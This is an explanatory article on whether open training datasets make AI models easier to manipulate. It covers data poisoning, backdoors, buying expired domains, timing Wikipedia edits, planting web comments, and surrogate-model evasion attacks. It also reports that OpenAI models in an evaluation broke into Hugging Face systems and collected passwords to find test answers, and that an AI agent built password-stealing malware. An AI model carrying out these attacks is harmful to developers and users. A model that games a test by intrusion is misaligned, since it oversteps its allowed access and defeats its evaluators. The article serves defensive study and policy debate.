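# Open datasets and AI security: whether releasing training data makes manipulation easier to carry out and harder to detect

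## What an open dataset is and how training data can be attacked

An open dataset is data that its makers release for anyone to obtain and use. AI developers rely on such datasets because a modern model learns from examples rather than from rules a programmer writes, and it needs an enormous number of examples. The full set of documents or images a model learns from is its corpus. The corpus of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, holds billions of documents, most of them from the public web.

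Strangers wrote nearly all of that material, some of them can still change it, and in some cases anyone can download and study the finished corpus. Some people argue that this openness makes models easier to manipulate and the manipulation harder to notice. Others reply that outsiders can only check data they can see, and that secret datasets face much the same attacks. Both sides tend to use "open" loosely, and much of their disagreement depends on which kind of openness they mean.

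### From web page to corpus

A small hobby site's page on adjusting bicycle brakes can end up in a language model's training data after a crawler, a program that visits web addresses and saves what it finds, copies it. Common Crawl, a foundation that releases such copies to the public, publishes a new archive roughly every month. The October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages, or 371 tebibytes of uncompressed content (a tebibyte is a little over a trillion bytes). The August archive covered 33.1 million registered domains and included 0.7 billion addresses that the crawler had never visited before, according to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026).

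Raw pages make poor training material, so developers put them through a curation pipeline, the series of steps that turns a crawl into a corpus. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of language models from the research institute Ai2, reports the number of documents at nearly every step. The Olmo team started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl archives reaching to the end of 2024. If the crawler had saved the brake page ten times, it counted as ten documents.

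First, a program extracts the page's readable text, here the instructions about brakes, and discards the formatting code. The team then filtered out pages from sites on a blocklist of spam and adult content, pages that were too short or too long, pages with too many symbols or too few letters, pages with repetitive text or common spam phrases, and pages that a small language-identification model did not classify as English. This filtering removed about 85% of the documents, leaving 38.8 billion.

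Removing duplicates cut the pool by another three quarters. The team first removed exact copies. It then grouped near-copies, such as the same article on two sites with different headers, and kept only the most recently crawled version from each group. So if the owner of the brake page had changed one sentence between two crawls, the newer wording would normally be kept. A last pass removed long passages that recurred across documents, leaving 9.7 billion documents.

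The team then sorted these by topic into 24 groups and by quality into 20 tiers within each group. The quality scores came from a classifier that learned what good text looks like mostly from collections of questions, answers and chatbot conversations. Finally, the team decided how much of each group to use. In *Olmo 3*'s example, the bottom 40% of a topic is removed and each page in the top 5% appears seven times in the training data. The final mix contained 3.15 billion web documents, about one for every eighty at the start, and these supply 76% of the corpus. Academic papers, code and mathematics make up nearly all the rest, and Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks contribute 0.04%.

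Other teams take much the same steps in a different order. *CuraWeb* (2026) also began with Common Crawl and extracted the text with the same program, but it removed exact duplicates before applying a blocklist. Removing duplicates reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and the blocklist reduced those to 39.1 billion. Both CuraWeb and Olmo followed the recipe of an earlier dataset, DCLM, and Olmo reused part of DCLM's extracted text. The steps are meant to improve quality and reduce cost, and only the blocklists and spam filters concern the intentions of whoever wrote the page.

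### Three senses of "open"

A dataset is open to contribution if outsiders can add to or change its source material, as they can with Wikipedia or the public web. It is published if outsiders can read it. It is shared if many developers train on the same copy or on copies derived from it. A dataset can have any of these properties without the others.

The Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York lets anyone download its collection data and its images of public-domain works, but it does not accept outside contributions to the data. The files come from an internal database, so the museum takes no pull requests, the usual way for outsiders to propose changes to a project on the code-hosting site GitHub. To falsify an entry, an outsider would have to break into the museum's systems or deceive its staff.

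An index dataset is a list of web addresses for images or texts that stay on servers the dataset's makers do not control. Outsiders cannot edit the list, but whoever runs one of the servers can change what a downloader receives, and so can anyone who buys an expired domain name. Two developers who use the same list a year apart may end up with different data. In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, a review of how transparency affects the security of language models, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) count such a list as open data if others can largely reconstruct the material from it, but they call it a weaker form of release.

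Now suppose that a company crawls the web itself and keeps the result secret. This dataset is closed in two of the three senses, because outsiders cannot read it and no other developer trains on it. It is still open to contribution, because the owner of the brake page can write anything there and the company's crawler may collect it.

A company can also train a secret model on a public dataset. The dataset is then open but the model is not, and outsiders may not know that the model depends on it, so someone who found a manipulated document would not know whom to warn. A model is fully open if its developer publishes the weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the training data and the pipeline. Zingg and colleagues count the Olmo series and the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 as fully open, and put OpenAI's GPT-5 family and Anthropic's Claude at the closed end of the range. NVIDIA's Nemotron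 3 models are only partly open, because NVIDIA withholds some of the training data that it lacks the right to redistribute.

| Dataset | Open to contribution | Published | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Museum collection data | No | Yes | If developers choose to use it |
| Index dataset | Through the servers behind the addresses | The list, and the content while it stays online | The list, though copies of the content can differ |
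| Secret corpus from a company's own web crawl | Yes | No | No |
| Public dataset behind a closed model | Depends on the source | Yes, but its use may be secret | Often |

### Poisoning, backdoors and evasion

An attacker can target a model while it is being trained or after training ends. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) uses this division in its standard vocabulary of attacks on AI systems.

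In data poisoning, an attacker adds or changes training data to alter the behaviour of the resulting model. In a simple example from *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021), a data collector relabels a picture of a fighter jet as "passenger jet", and a model trained on the picture becomes more likely to make the same mistake. Lohn notes that such a crude swap may be too easy to spot. In a subtler demonstration, researchers left every label correct but made tiny changes to pictures of frogs, and the model trained on them mistook planes for frogs. A language model learns from web text without such labels, by predicting how the text continues, so the poison is the text itself, for instance pages that pair a certain phrase with a certain kind of answer.

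A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input. To use one planted by poisoning, an attacker must first place the poisoned data and later present the trigger to the finished model. Lohn describes a face recognition system for which the trigger was a particular pair of eyeglasses. For a language model, the trigger can be a word or phrase, and NIST gives the example of one that makes the model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. An attacker can also plant a backdoor by altering a model's weights, then pass on the altered copy under the original name.

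An evasion attack uses a crafted input to make a trained model err, without changing its training data. NIST describes printed eyeglass frames that cause a face recognition system to miss the wearer or mistake them for someone else. The backdoored system had learned from the attacker's images to respond to one pair of glasses. With the printed frames, the attacker instead searched for a pattern that a system trained without tampering would misread.

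Searching for a misleading input is easiest when the attacker has access to the target model. Without it, an attacker can train an imitation, called a surrogate model, find an input that misleads it, and then try that input on the target. A published dataset might help with evasion, even though evasion doesn't alter the training data, because the attacker could train the surrogate on the same data as the target. Security researchers use the term attack surface for all the points where an attacker can affect a system or learn something useful for attacking it.

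### The case against openness

Researchers knew about poisoning long before language models. NIST traces the first attacks to 2006, against software that recognised computer worms, and 2008, against spam filters. Andrew Lohn set out the concern for policymakers in June 2021, in the brief just mentioned, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The brief covers the datasets, trained models and code libraries that machine learning developers borrow from one another. Lohn argued that trusting these resources was a security weakness, because tampering with one could affect every product that used it.

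Much of Lohn's evidence came from ordinary software. In 2014, a flaw in OpenSSL, an encryption tool maintained by a handful of volunteers, left at least 44 of the top 100 websites vulnerable. He also covered closed products. Attackers broke into the network equipment maker Juniper Networks and altered its code, and a password they hid there went unnoticed for two years. His leading example of a dataset was ImageNet, which contains 14 million hand-labelled images. That is tiny compared with the corpora used to train today's language models, most of whose documents go into training without anyone having read them for that purpose.

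Lohn proposed safeguards rather than an end to sharing: a repository of known-good versions, competitions to find better detectors, and teams that would attack these resources to test them. In its summary of the brief, CSET also urges the US government to keep supporting the "culture of sharing innovations". Lohn thought the risks were likely to be significant but conceded that it was hard to know how serious they were.

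Others have drawn a stronger conclusion from the same worries, namely that releasing training data makes AI less secure. That argument has four premises.

1. Outsiders can insert data. Developers gather text and images from places where anyone can post, so an attacker needs no access to the developer's own systems.
2. Publication gives attackers useful knowledge. They can study what a model learned from and, where the developer also releases the pipeline, which pages its filters let through. Ai2, for example, has released the classifier that scored pages for Olmo 3, so anyone can run a page through it before posting.
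3. Sharing spreads one manipulation to many models. If several developers train on the same copy, an attacker has to succeed only once.
4. In a very large corpus, manipulated data cannot be found. NIST says more cautiously that finding it "may be very difficult".

Two quantities matter for the fourth premise. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that is poisoned, not the number of poisoned documents. A hundred poisoned documents among the 3.87 billion in Olmo 3's final mix would give a rate of about one in 39 million, and Zingg and colleagues report that a few poisoned documents are often enough to plant a backdoor. The false positive rate is the share of clean documents that a detector wrongly flags. At a false positive rate of one in a thousand, a detector run over the same mix would flag nearly four million clean documents, and someone would have to find the hundred poisoned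 ones among them.

The first premise uses "open" in the sense of contribution, the second in the sense of publication, and the third in the sense of sharing. The fourth is about size. Even if all four are true, they show only that attackers can harm models through open datasets. To conclude that openness makes AI less secure, one needs a fifth premise, seldom stated, that closed data would be more secure. The comparison has to be with a realistic alternative, such as a company's private crawl of the web, not with a hypothetical corpus that no outsider ever touched.

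### The case for openness

Defenders of open data deny the fifth premise. They point out that a secret corpus from the public web includes the same pages from the same strangers. They also argue that publication helps, because it lets people with no stake in the developer's reputation search the documents and check their provenance, the record of where data came from, when it was collected and what has happened to it since. Zingg and colleagues trace this idea to the "many eyes" principle of open-source software, according to which enough independent reviewers will make every bug easy to find, but they dispute that the principle applies to language models.

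Outside inspection of an open dataset improves security only if someone with the necessary skill examines the data and finds manipulation that the attacker tried to hide. The developer must then be able to act on the discovery. Deleting a document from a dataset is easy, but a model that has already learned from it may need repair or retraining, and other developers may have copies of the old version.

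The fourth premise of the case against openness matters to both arguments. If nobody can find manipulated documents among billions, only attackers gain from reading the data. If some people can find them, who is allowed to look becomes important.

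## How outsiders get manipulated data into open datasets

Anyone can publish a web page, but few pages reach a model. The Olmo team kept about one web document in eighty, and an attacker cannot choose which. Most research on poisoning does not address this difficulty. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues noted in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that hundreds of papers start from the assumption that an attacker can already change the training data, and then study the consequences. They asked whether an outsider with little money and no inside knowledge could make such a change, and found two ways to do it, one using a published list of web addresses and the other a predictable timetable.

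### Buying expired addresses

LAION-400M is an index dataset of 408 million image addresses, each with a caption. Developers use it to train models that connect pictures with words. The images are hosted on millions of domains, and when a domain's registration expires, an attacker can buy it and put other pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the makers of the list and its later users see different content. The attacker cannot change the captions, because they are stored in the list itself.

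Starting in 2022, they looked up every domain in ten such datasets. They counted the images on expired domains and the images an attacker could control by spending $1,000 on expired domains that were for sale. The table shows six of the ten datasets, and the values in its last column are minimums.

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% |
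| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |

Older lists generally have more dead addresses, but new lists have some too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so some of its addresses were already dead when it was released, and an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images that day for under $1,000. At July 2023 prices, control of 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M (about 41,000 and 75,000 images, respectively) would have cost $60 a year.

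Buying expired domains helps an attacker only if people still download the dataset. To check this, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset, answered every image request with an error message, and logged the requests. They counted a visitor as a downloader only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains and at least half of its requests there were for those images. Even so, they found more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned.

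They then tested the effects of poisoning using a private copy of LAION-400M. For each target, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, choosing only images on domains that an attacker could afford. Some attacks aimed to make the trained model misclassify a particular picture, for instance by labelling an unrelated photograph "apple", and these worked for 60% of the targets. Others aimed to make an image generator's safety filter flag a harmless picture as unsafe, and these worked for about 90%. The percentages are rough because there were only ten targets of each kind, but they show that an attacker doesn't need to control the captions.

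Carlini and colleagues also checked whether someone had already carried out the attack by looking for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. In CC-3M, a smaller dataset for which they had the original files, they found one such domain, and its new owner was a speculator who showed advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M, but they could inspect only a sample of its many domains with altered images.

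Users can now avoid the $60 attack for some of these datasets. By the paper's 2024 version, six of them came with hashes, digital fingerprints that show whether an image has changed, and the most popular download tool could check them. But users have to turn the check on, and three large datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

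Developers who want Wikipedia's text normally use the snapshots, or complete copies, that Wikipedia releases. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but if the copying program reaches an article after a malicious edit and before the correction, the snapshot permanently contains the malicious version. Carlini and colleagues call deliberately exploiting this gap "frontrunning."

When researchers studied the English Wikipedia, a program saved a snapshot of it twice a month. The program went through the articles in a regular order and at a steady pace, so the researchers could estimate when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. From 18 months of edit history, they also estimated that about a third of corrections took more than an hour. They calculated from these two estimates that a well-timed malicious edit would get into the snapshot for at least 6.5% of English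 articles.

For other languages the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of the 35 Wikipedias examined were more exposed than the English one. A small Wikipedia takes less time to copy and changes less between snapshots, which makes the timing easier to predict. Datasets in those languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia.

Carlini and colleagues did not edit any articles, so these rates are calculations for an attack that no one has tried. They did not expect anyone to reach such rates in practice, because Wikipedia limits rapid editing and bans offenders. An attacker targeting only a few articles would have a better chance, and could try again if a volunteer undid the first edit before the article was copied. The researchers reported the weakness to Wikipedia and suggested several remedies, including copying the articles in random order.

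### Posting comments on ordinary pages

Wikipedia is a tiny part of a modern corpus. It supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, so even 6.5% of its articles would be about one document in 23,000. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to add text to the rest of the web and chose comment sections. If a hobbyist lets visitors comment on a page about bicycle brakes, an attacker can add text to that page, and automated tools can repeat this on thousands of sites.

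The attacker does not know which pages a developer will use, so Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that an attempt on a page from a typical crawl ends with the planted text in a corpus. Three things have to happen: the page must have comments, the planted comment must survive when a program extracts the page's text, and the page must pass the developer's filters. The chance of inclusion is the product of the three probabilities, each calculated among the pages that got through the stage before:

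0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%

The first number comes from 181,857 pages in a Common Crawl archive, of which 3.4% had comments. For the second, Graf and colleagues replaced the real comments in saved copies of such pages with short questions and answers, 37.5 words long on average. They then ran the extraction program that the Olmo team had used, which kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The third number combines three of Olmo 3's filters. General rules on features such as length and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages, the English-language filters let through 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier let through 47.1% of what remained. The paper's introduction gives the final result as 0.15% instead of 0.13%.

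These filters accept or reject whole pages, so whether a planted comment gets through depends mostly on the article above it. Pages with planted comments passed 5.5% of the time, not much less often than the 7.2% for pages with their original comments. Graf and colleagues also had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, rewrite planted comments over several rounds based on the filters' results, but the rewritten comments did not survive significantly more often.

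Earlier experiments by other researchers planted backdoors with 250 poisoned documents. To get that many into a corpus, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages at a success rate of 0.13% (250 ÷ 0.0013), or about 167,000 at 0.15%. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million pages, which they think automated commenting could reach.

The first probability is probably too high for an anonymous attacker because it includes pages where visitors need an account to comment. In a larger count by the same team, only 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. If the attacker could use only those, the overall chance would drop to about 0.03%, and 250 successes would take more than 800,000 pages. Server-side spam protection, which is not visible in a saved page, would reduce the chance further. Other developers' filters might be stricter or looser than Olmo 3's.

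Graf and colleagues also point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents would be more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. An attacker would have to post on every page with comments to reach 0.13%, so it is an upper limit. The calculation for 250 documents is a better guide to what an attacker might attempt.

An advertiser can also place text on strangers' pages, but Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in the more than one million advertising slots they examined in Common Crawl. About 93% of the slots were empty, because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl's crawler does not run them. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most slots filled, but three quarters of them held a separate frame whose contents are not accessible from the surrounding page. A few slots contained readable text, all of it either Google's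 own topic suggestions or stray code.

If a developer has a language model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training, the rewriting can also remove planted text. When Graf and colleagues rewrote poisoned pages this way, a claim that one company was better than another survived in 65% of them, a trigger phrase for a backdoor in only 7%, and strings of random characters in about 1%. Rewriting therefore protects better against backdoors than against plain propaganda.

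### What the planted text did to models

Getting text into a corpus is not enough to change a model noticeably. To measure the effect, Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), on web text from Dolma 3 mixed with small amounts of planted text. The planted text favoured one company over a rival: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short exchanges, planted 40 and kept 20 for testing.

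The test used pairs of sentences that were identical except that the two names were swapped. Graf and colleagues scored each model by how often it rated the attacker's version as more probable. They tested each model twice, first after its basic training and again after instruction tuning, which trains a text predictor on example conversations to turn it into an assistant. The instruction tuning data contained no poison. Models trained on clean data scored slightly above 50%. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to the score when it made up 0.001% or 0.1% of the training text.

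| Model size | Before tuning, 0.001% | Before tuning, 0.1% | After tuning, 0.001% | After tuning, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Before instruction tuning, the poison shifted every model, and at the lower poisoning rate it shifted the larger models more. Instruction tuning then removed most of the shift. At the higher rate, about 40% of it remained in the smallest model, about 14% in the largest, and only about 4% in the 709-million model.

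The results in the table come from planted text laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily recognise. Graf and colleagues also tried the same exchanges without labels, so that they read like ordinary comments. These worked almost as well before tuning, but in the largest model the effect disappeared after tuning.

The amounts of planted text were also much larger than 250 comments. The 1.3-billion model learned from about 52 billion tokens, the word fragments a language model splits text into. The lower rate of 0.001% is therefore about 520,000 tokens, or roughly ten thousand comments of the length used in the filtering test. At a success rate of 0.13%, getting that many comments into the corpus would take attempts on nearly eight million pages. The experiments with 250 documents planted backdoors and did not try to shift opinions. Graf and colleagues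 show that comments can reach a corpus and, separately, that such text can sway a model, but no one has yet shown that a feasible number of comments would sway a finished chatbot.

### Two real cases

VirusTotal is a website where anyone can upload a suspicious file and see how scanners from many security companies classify it. The companies also learn from the uploaded files, so the site works as a shared dataset that anyone can add to. In 2020 someone uploaded a batch of altered versions of one ransomware program, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. According to the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID, 2023), researchers noticed that all the files had the same creation time and traced them to a tool that automatically rewrites a program's code. Some of the altered files would not run, but scanners still assigned them to the ransomware family.

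AVID took the case from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that collects attacks on AI systems. MITRE's original entry, preserved in a code repository under the heading *added VirusTotal case-study*, credits the report to Christiaan Beek of the security company McAfee. In the entry, MITRE claims that the samples poisoned the dataset from which models learn to recognise this ransomware, but it documents only that scanners gave misleading labels to files in a shared collection. It does not compare a detector trained on those files with one trained without them, which would be needed to show an effect through training.

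The other, much larger case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources. According to ISD's *Link by link* (2025), it has about 90 sites with more than six million articles. Few people read them, and disinformation researchers at the American Sunlight Project suspected that they were intended for software. The researchers called the tactic "LLM grooming", though they described the intent only as "potential" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

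Pravda's articles can affect a chatbot if a developer trains the model on them, or if the chatbot finds them while searching the web to answer a question, which is called retrieval. Retrieval doesn't require a poisoned corpus, and the chatbot's operator can prevent it by blocking the site. Press coverage has often confused training with retrieval. In March 2025 the company NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated Pravda's claims in 33% of answers to relevant questions. Meduza (2025), a Russian news outlet, said in its headline that the network had flooded "training data", but the NewsGuard passage it quoted was about "retrieved data".

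Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, doubted the 33% figure. They objected that NewsGuard had not released its full set of questions, had chosen obscure ones, and had counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation along with answers that endorsed it. In April 2025 they asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeatedly and from two countries. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Nearly all the links came from Microsoft's Copilot, and only four of the 34 answers used the link to support the claim.

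Almost all the links appeared in answers to very specific questions that matched Pravda stories and that mainstream outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the chatbots were searching in a "data void", where there was little to find besides Pravda. The links are good evidence of retrieval but weaker evidence against an effect through training, because training on Pravda stories would also influence a model most on subjects about which little else exists.

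More recent retrieval figures are also low. The German broadcaster NDR counted more than 800,000 articles on the German Pravda site, but chatbots cited the network in answering only two of NDR's 30 test questions, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

The most direct evidence on training comes from *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. DFRLab searched Common Crawl for pages from the English-language Pravda site and found 37 up to November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Pravda pages are therefore in the raw data used to build many corpora, although a single monthly Common Crawl archive holds around two billion pages and many of the 40,000 may not pass a developer's filters.

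DFRLab then tested whether Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, had learned such material by giving it the first sentence of an article and checking whether it continued the article word for word. This test could not work for Pravda, because most of the network's articles are newer than the model's training data, which ends in December 2023. The model reproduced almost exactly an article from the Russian state outlet RT with a false story about biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model could not reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, a site in another Russian influence campaign, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages.

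A Chinese-linked network called Glassbridge mostly failed for the same reason as the advertisements. Its pages load their text through scripts, so Common Crawl saved the pages without the text.

DFRLab's conclusion that training data "has already been compromised" is true in the limited sense that a model trained on and memorised at least one piece of propaganda, an RT article. However, RT publishes for human readers, and continuing an article from its first sentence is different from repeating its claims to a user who asks about Ukraine. The evidence on Pravda shows an effect through retrieval and a growing presence in Common Crawl, but so far no effect through training. Some developers exclude such sites without waiting for proof. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual language model, describes removing Pravda and other sites under EU sanctions from the training data.

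### How sharing spreads a manipulation

Critics of openness also argue that an attacker who poisons a shared dataset has to succeed only once. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3 and all the documents in two other widely used corpora, DCLM and FineWeb. One manipulated page in Common Crawl could therefore end up in several corpora and reach every model trained on them, although not all corpora will necessarily include it, since each team filters differently. Some of this spread would happen even if developers shared no data, because a company's private crawler may collect the same page.

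An attack on a large dataset can also reach datasets derived from it. Carlini and colleagues found that people seldom download the largest image lists in full and instead take smaller selections, such as LAION-Aesthetics, which consists almost entirely of images from LAION-2B-en. An attacker who buys a domain in the large list also controls any images from that domain in the selections, and someone who trains on a selection may never hear of a warning about the larger list.

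Copying can also protect people. A developer who downloaded the images in LAION-400M before a domain changed hands has the original image, and so does everyone who receives a copy of that download. For an index dataset, the date of the download matters more than the date of the list. But if a finished snapshot contains a malicious edit, correcting the live site does not fix the copies people already have.

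Text also spreads when other sites repeat it. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) documented links to Pravda on Wikipedia, and ISD found hundreds of other web pages that link to the network. A link doesn't copy the article, but if the linking page repeats Pravda's claim, a developer who blocks only Pravda's addresses will still collect the claim.

An attacker can also imitate a trusted dataset instead of altering it. Anyone can open an account on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish datasets and models. In May 2026, Vechron's *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset* described such an imitation. Its anonymous author claims to have copied the description and tags of a popular collection of programming examples and uploaded 1,050 examples, 50 of which would teach a model to write unsafe code when a certain comment appeared. By this account, people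 downloaded the dataset 2,400 times in six months. Hugging Face removed it within two days of the author's report but said it had no way to notify those who had downloaded it.

Nobody has confirmed the story, and the original page is gone. Even if the story is accurate, the people who downloaded the data may not have trained a model on it. The lack of a way to recall a dataset would be the more serious problem, because it would also affect a genuine dataset that was later found to contain poisoned data.

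### Harmful code that comes with a dataset

Some datasets come with a small program that unpacks and prepares the data. The program's author can use it to run commands on the computer of anyone who runs it. This is an ordinary software attack rather than data poisoning, because it harms the computer and the model may never train on a bad example. Arguments about the security of open datasets often include both kinds of attack because both reach users through the datasets they download.

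Such programs were rare when researchers first counted them. *Models Are Codes* (2024) reports finding nine malicious loading programs among more than 176,000 datasets on Hugging Face, about one in 20,000, and 91 malicious models among more than 705,000. Some of them stole passwords, and others gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer.

Most of the recent reports concern models. In July 2026, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) described three flaws in a popular software library that let a malicious model run code on any machine that loaded it. In November, the security company JFrog found an imitation of one of Meta's Llama models that contained a password-stealing program instead of a working model. An AI agent had built and uploaded it, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys*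 (2026). Hugging Face disabled all 13 related repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

The most serious incident began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in Hugging Face's software for processing uploads, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The dataset's code ran on one of Hugging Face's machines, and from there the intruder collected passwords and moved into several internal systems. The intruder was an AI system acting on its own. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intrusion had come from its models during an evaluation, and Fortune (2026) reported that they had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for the answers to a test.

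Hugging Face fixed both weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public datasets or models. An intruder able to alter those files could have changed a popular dataset for everyone who downloaded it afterwards, without buying a domain or posting comments. This risk exists because many developers rely on one distributor, so it would remain even if only paying customers could read the data.

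## What a published dataset tells an attacker

Reading a training dataset may help someone attack a model without changing any of the data. The attacker can train a surrogate model on the dataset and rehearse an evasion attack on the surrogate. They can also check which languages a chatbot's safety training barely covers. If the developer also releases its filters or detectors, a poisoner can practise getting past them.

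Researchers have measured how much an attacker gains from a good surrogate and from knowing the detector in advance, but mostly with small models that classify images or malware. The attacker's advantage in choosing a language is inferred rather than measured. Zingg and colleagues still ask for research that measures how much risk publishing the data adds for large language models.

### Rehearsing on a surrogate

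Suppose an attacker wants to upload a fake portrait to a website that uses a deepfake detector, a model that separates fabricated pictures of people from real ones. The website keeps the detector's weights secret, so the attacker collects real and fake portraits, ideally the ones the detector's developer used, and trains a surrogate detector on them. Because the attacker has the surrogate's weights, they can calculate which small changes to the fake portrait would best mislead it. They then upload the altered portrait and hope that the attack transfers, meaning that the website's detector makes the same mistake.

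Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, write the calculation as an optimisation problem. In slightly simplified form:

maximise ℓ(y, x′, ŵ) over x′, subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original picture, x′ the altered one, y the correct label ("fake") and ŵ the surrogate's weights. The loss ℓ measures how wrong the surrogate is, so the attacker looks for the altered picture that the surrogate gets most wrong. The limit ε keeps the change small.

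A toy surrogate might measure only two properties of a picture, blur around the face and camera noise, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Its score is 4 × blur − 3 × noise − 1, and it classifies a picture as fake if the score is above zero. A fake with blur 0.7 and noise 0.2 scores 1.2. If ε is 0.5, the attacker's best change lowers the blur to 0.3 and raises the noise to 0.5. The score drops to −1.3, so the surrogate classifies the picture as real.

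Whether the website's detector also accepts the altered picture depends on how the detector weighs blur and noise. If its score is 3 × blur − 4 × noise − 0.3, the alteration lowers the score from 1.0 to −1.4 and the attack transfers. But if the detector treats noise as a sign of forgery, with a score of 3 × blur + 4 × noise − 1.9, the score stays at 1.0 and the attack fails.

Demontis and colleagues measure this agreement by the cosine of the angle between the directions in which the two models' losses rise fastest. In the toy example, the cosine is 0.96 for the first detector, whose score fell by 96% of the maximum possible for a change of that size, and zero for the second. Two models trained on the same data should be more alike in which properties affect their scores. *Phantomware* (2026), a paper on malware detection, states that transfer is generally more likely when the two detectors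 have similar designs and training data.

An attacker may need only similar data, however. In one experiment, Demontis and colleagues trained target models on 5,900 images of handwritten eights and nines, and surrogates on 5,900 different ones. Attacks prepared on the surrogates also worked on the targets, and the simpler surrogates did about as well with a fifth of their images. Handwritten digits are an easy case, because a thousand images of an eight cover most of the ways people write it.

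### How much the target's own data adds

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) made the most direct measurement in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* They trained 60 detectors, one for each combination of six backbones (standard network designs), two kinds of pretraining (earlier training on a different task) and five sets of training data. Four of the sets each contained one kind of forgery, such as swapped or edited faces, and the fifth contained all four kinds.

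They then altered 2,000 fake pictures to fool each detector and tried the altered versions on the other 59. They did this with AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks, and with CW-EOT, which looks for changes that still work after someone slightly rotates, shifts or resizes the picture. An attack counted as a success if the target had recognised the original as fake but accepted the altered version as real. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of match between surrogate and target added to the success rate, with the other measured differences held constant.

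| Shared by surrogate and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | +22.3 | +13.5 |
| Pretraining | +9.4 | +21.3 |
| Training data | +3.2 | +19.0 |
| Broad family of designs | +3.7 | +7.1 |

The value of the training data therefore depends heavily on the attack. A gain of 19 points is large for CW-EOT, which succeeded only 19.5% of the time on average over all pairs. But the detectors that did not share data had learned from different kinds of forgery, so the 19 points are the gain from having the target's data instead of, say, edited faces when the target learned from swapped ones. An attacker who knew that the target had learned from swapped faces could make new ones, and Mamede and colleagues did not test how well a surrogate trained on those would do.

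They also tested attacks without the target's backbone or its complete set of fakes. For most targets this left 30 surrogates, and using both methods with each one produced 60 altered versions of each picture. On average, at least one version fooled the target for 64.5% of the pictures, compared with 96.4% when all 59 surrogates were available. Both figures are upper limits, because a real attacker would have to submit many versions to find the one that works, and the website might notice. The difference between them reflects the loss of both the backbone and the data, so it can't show how much the data alone helped.

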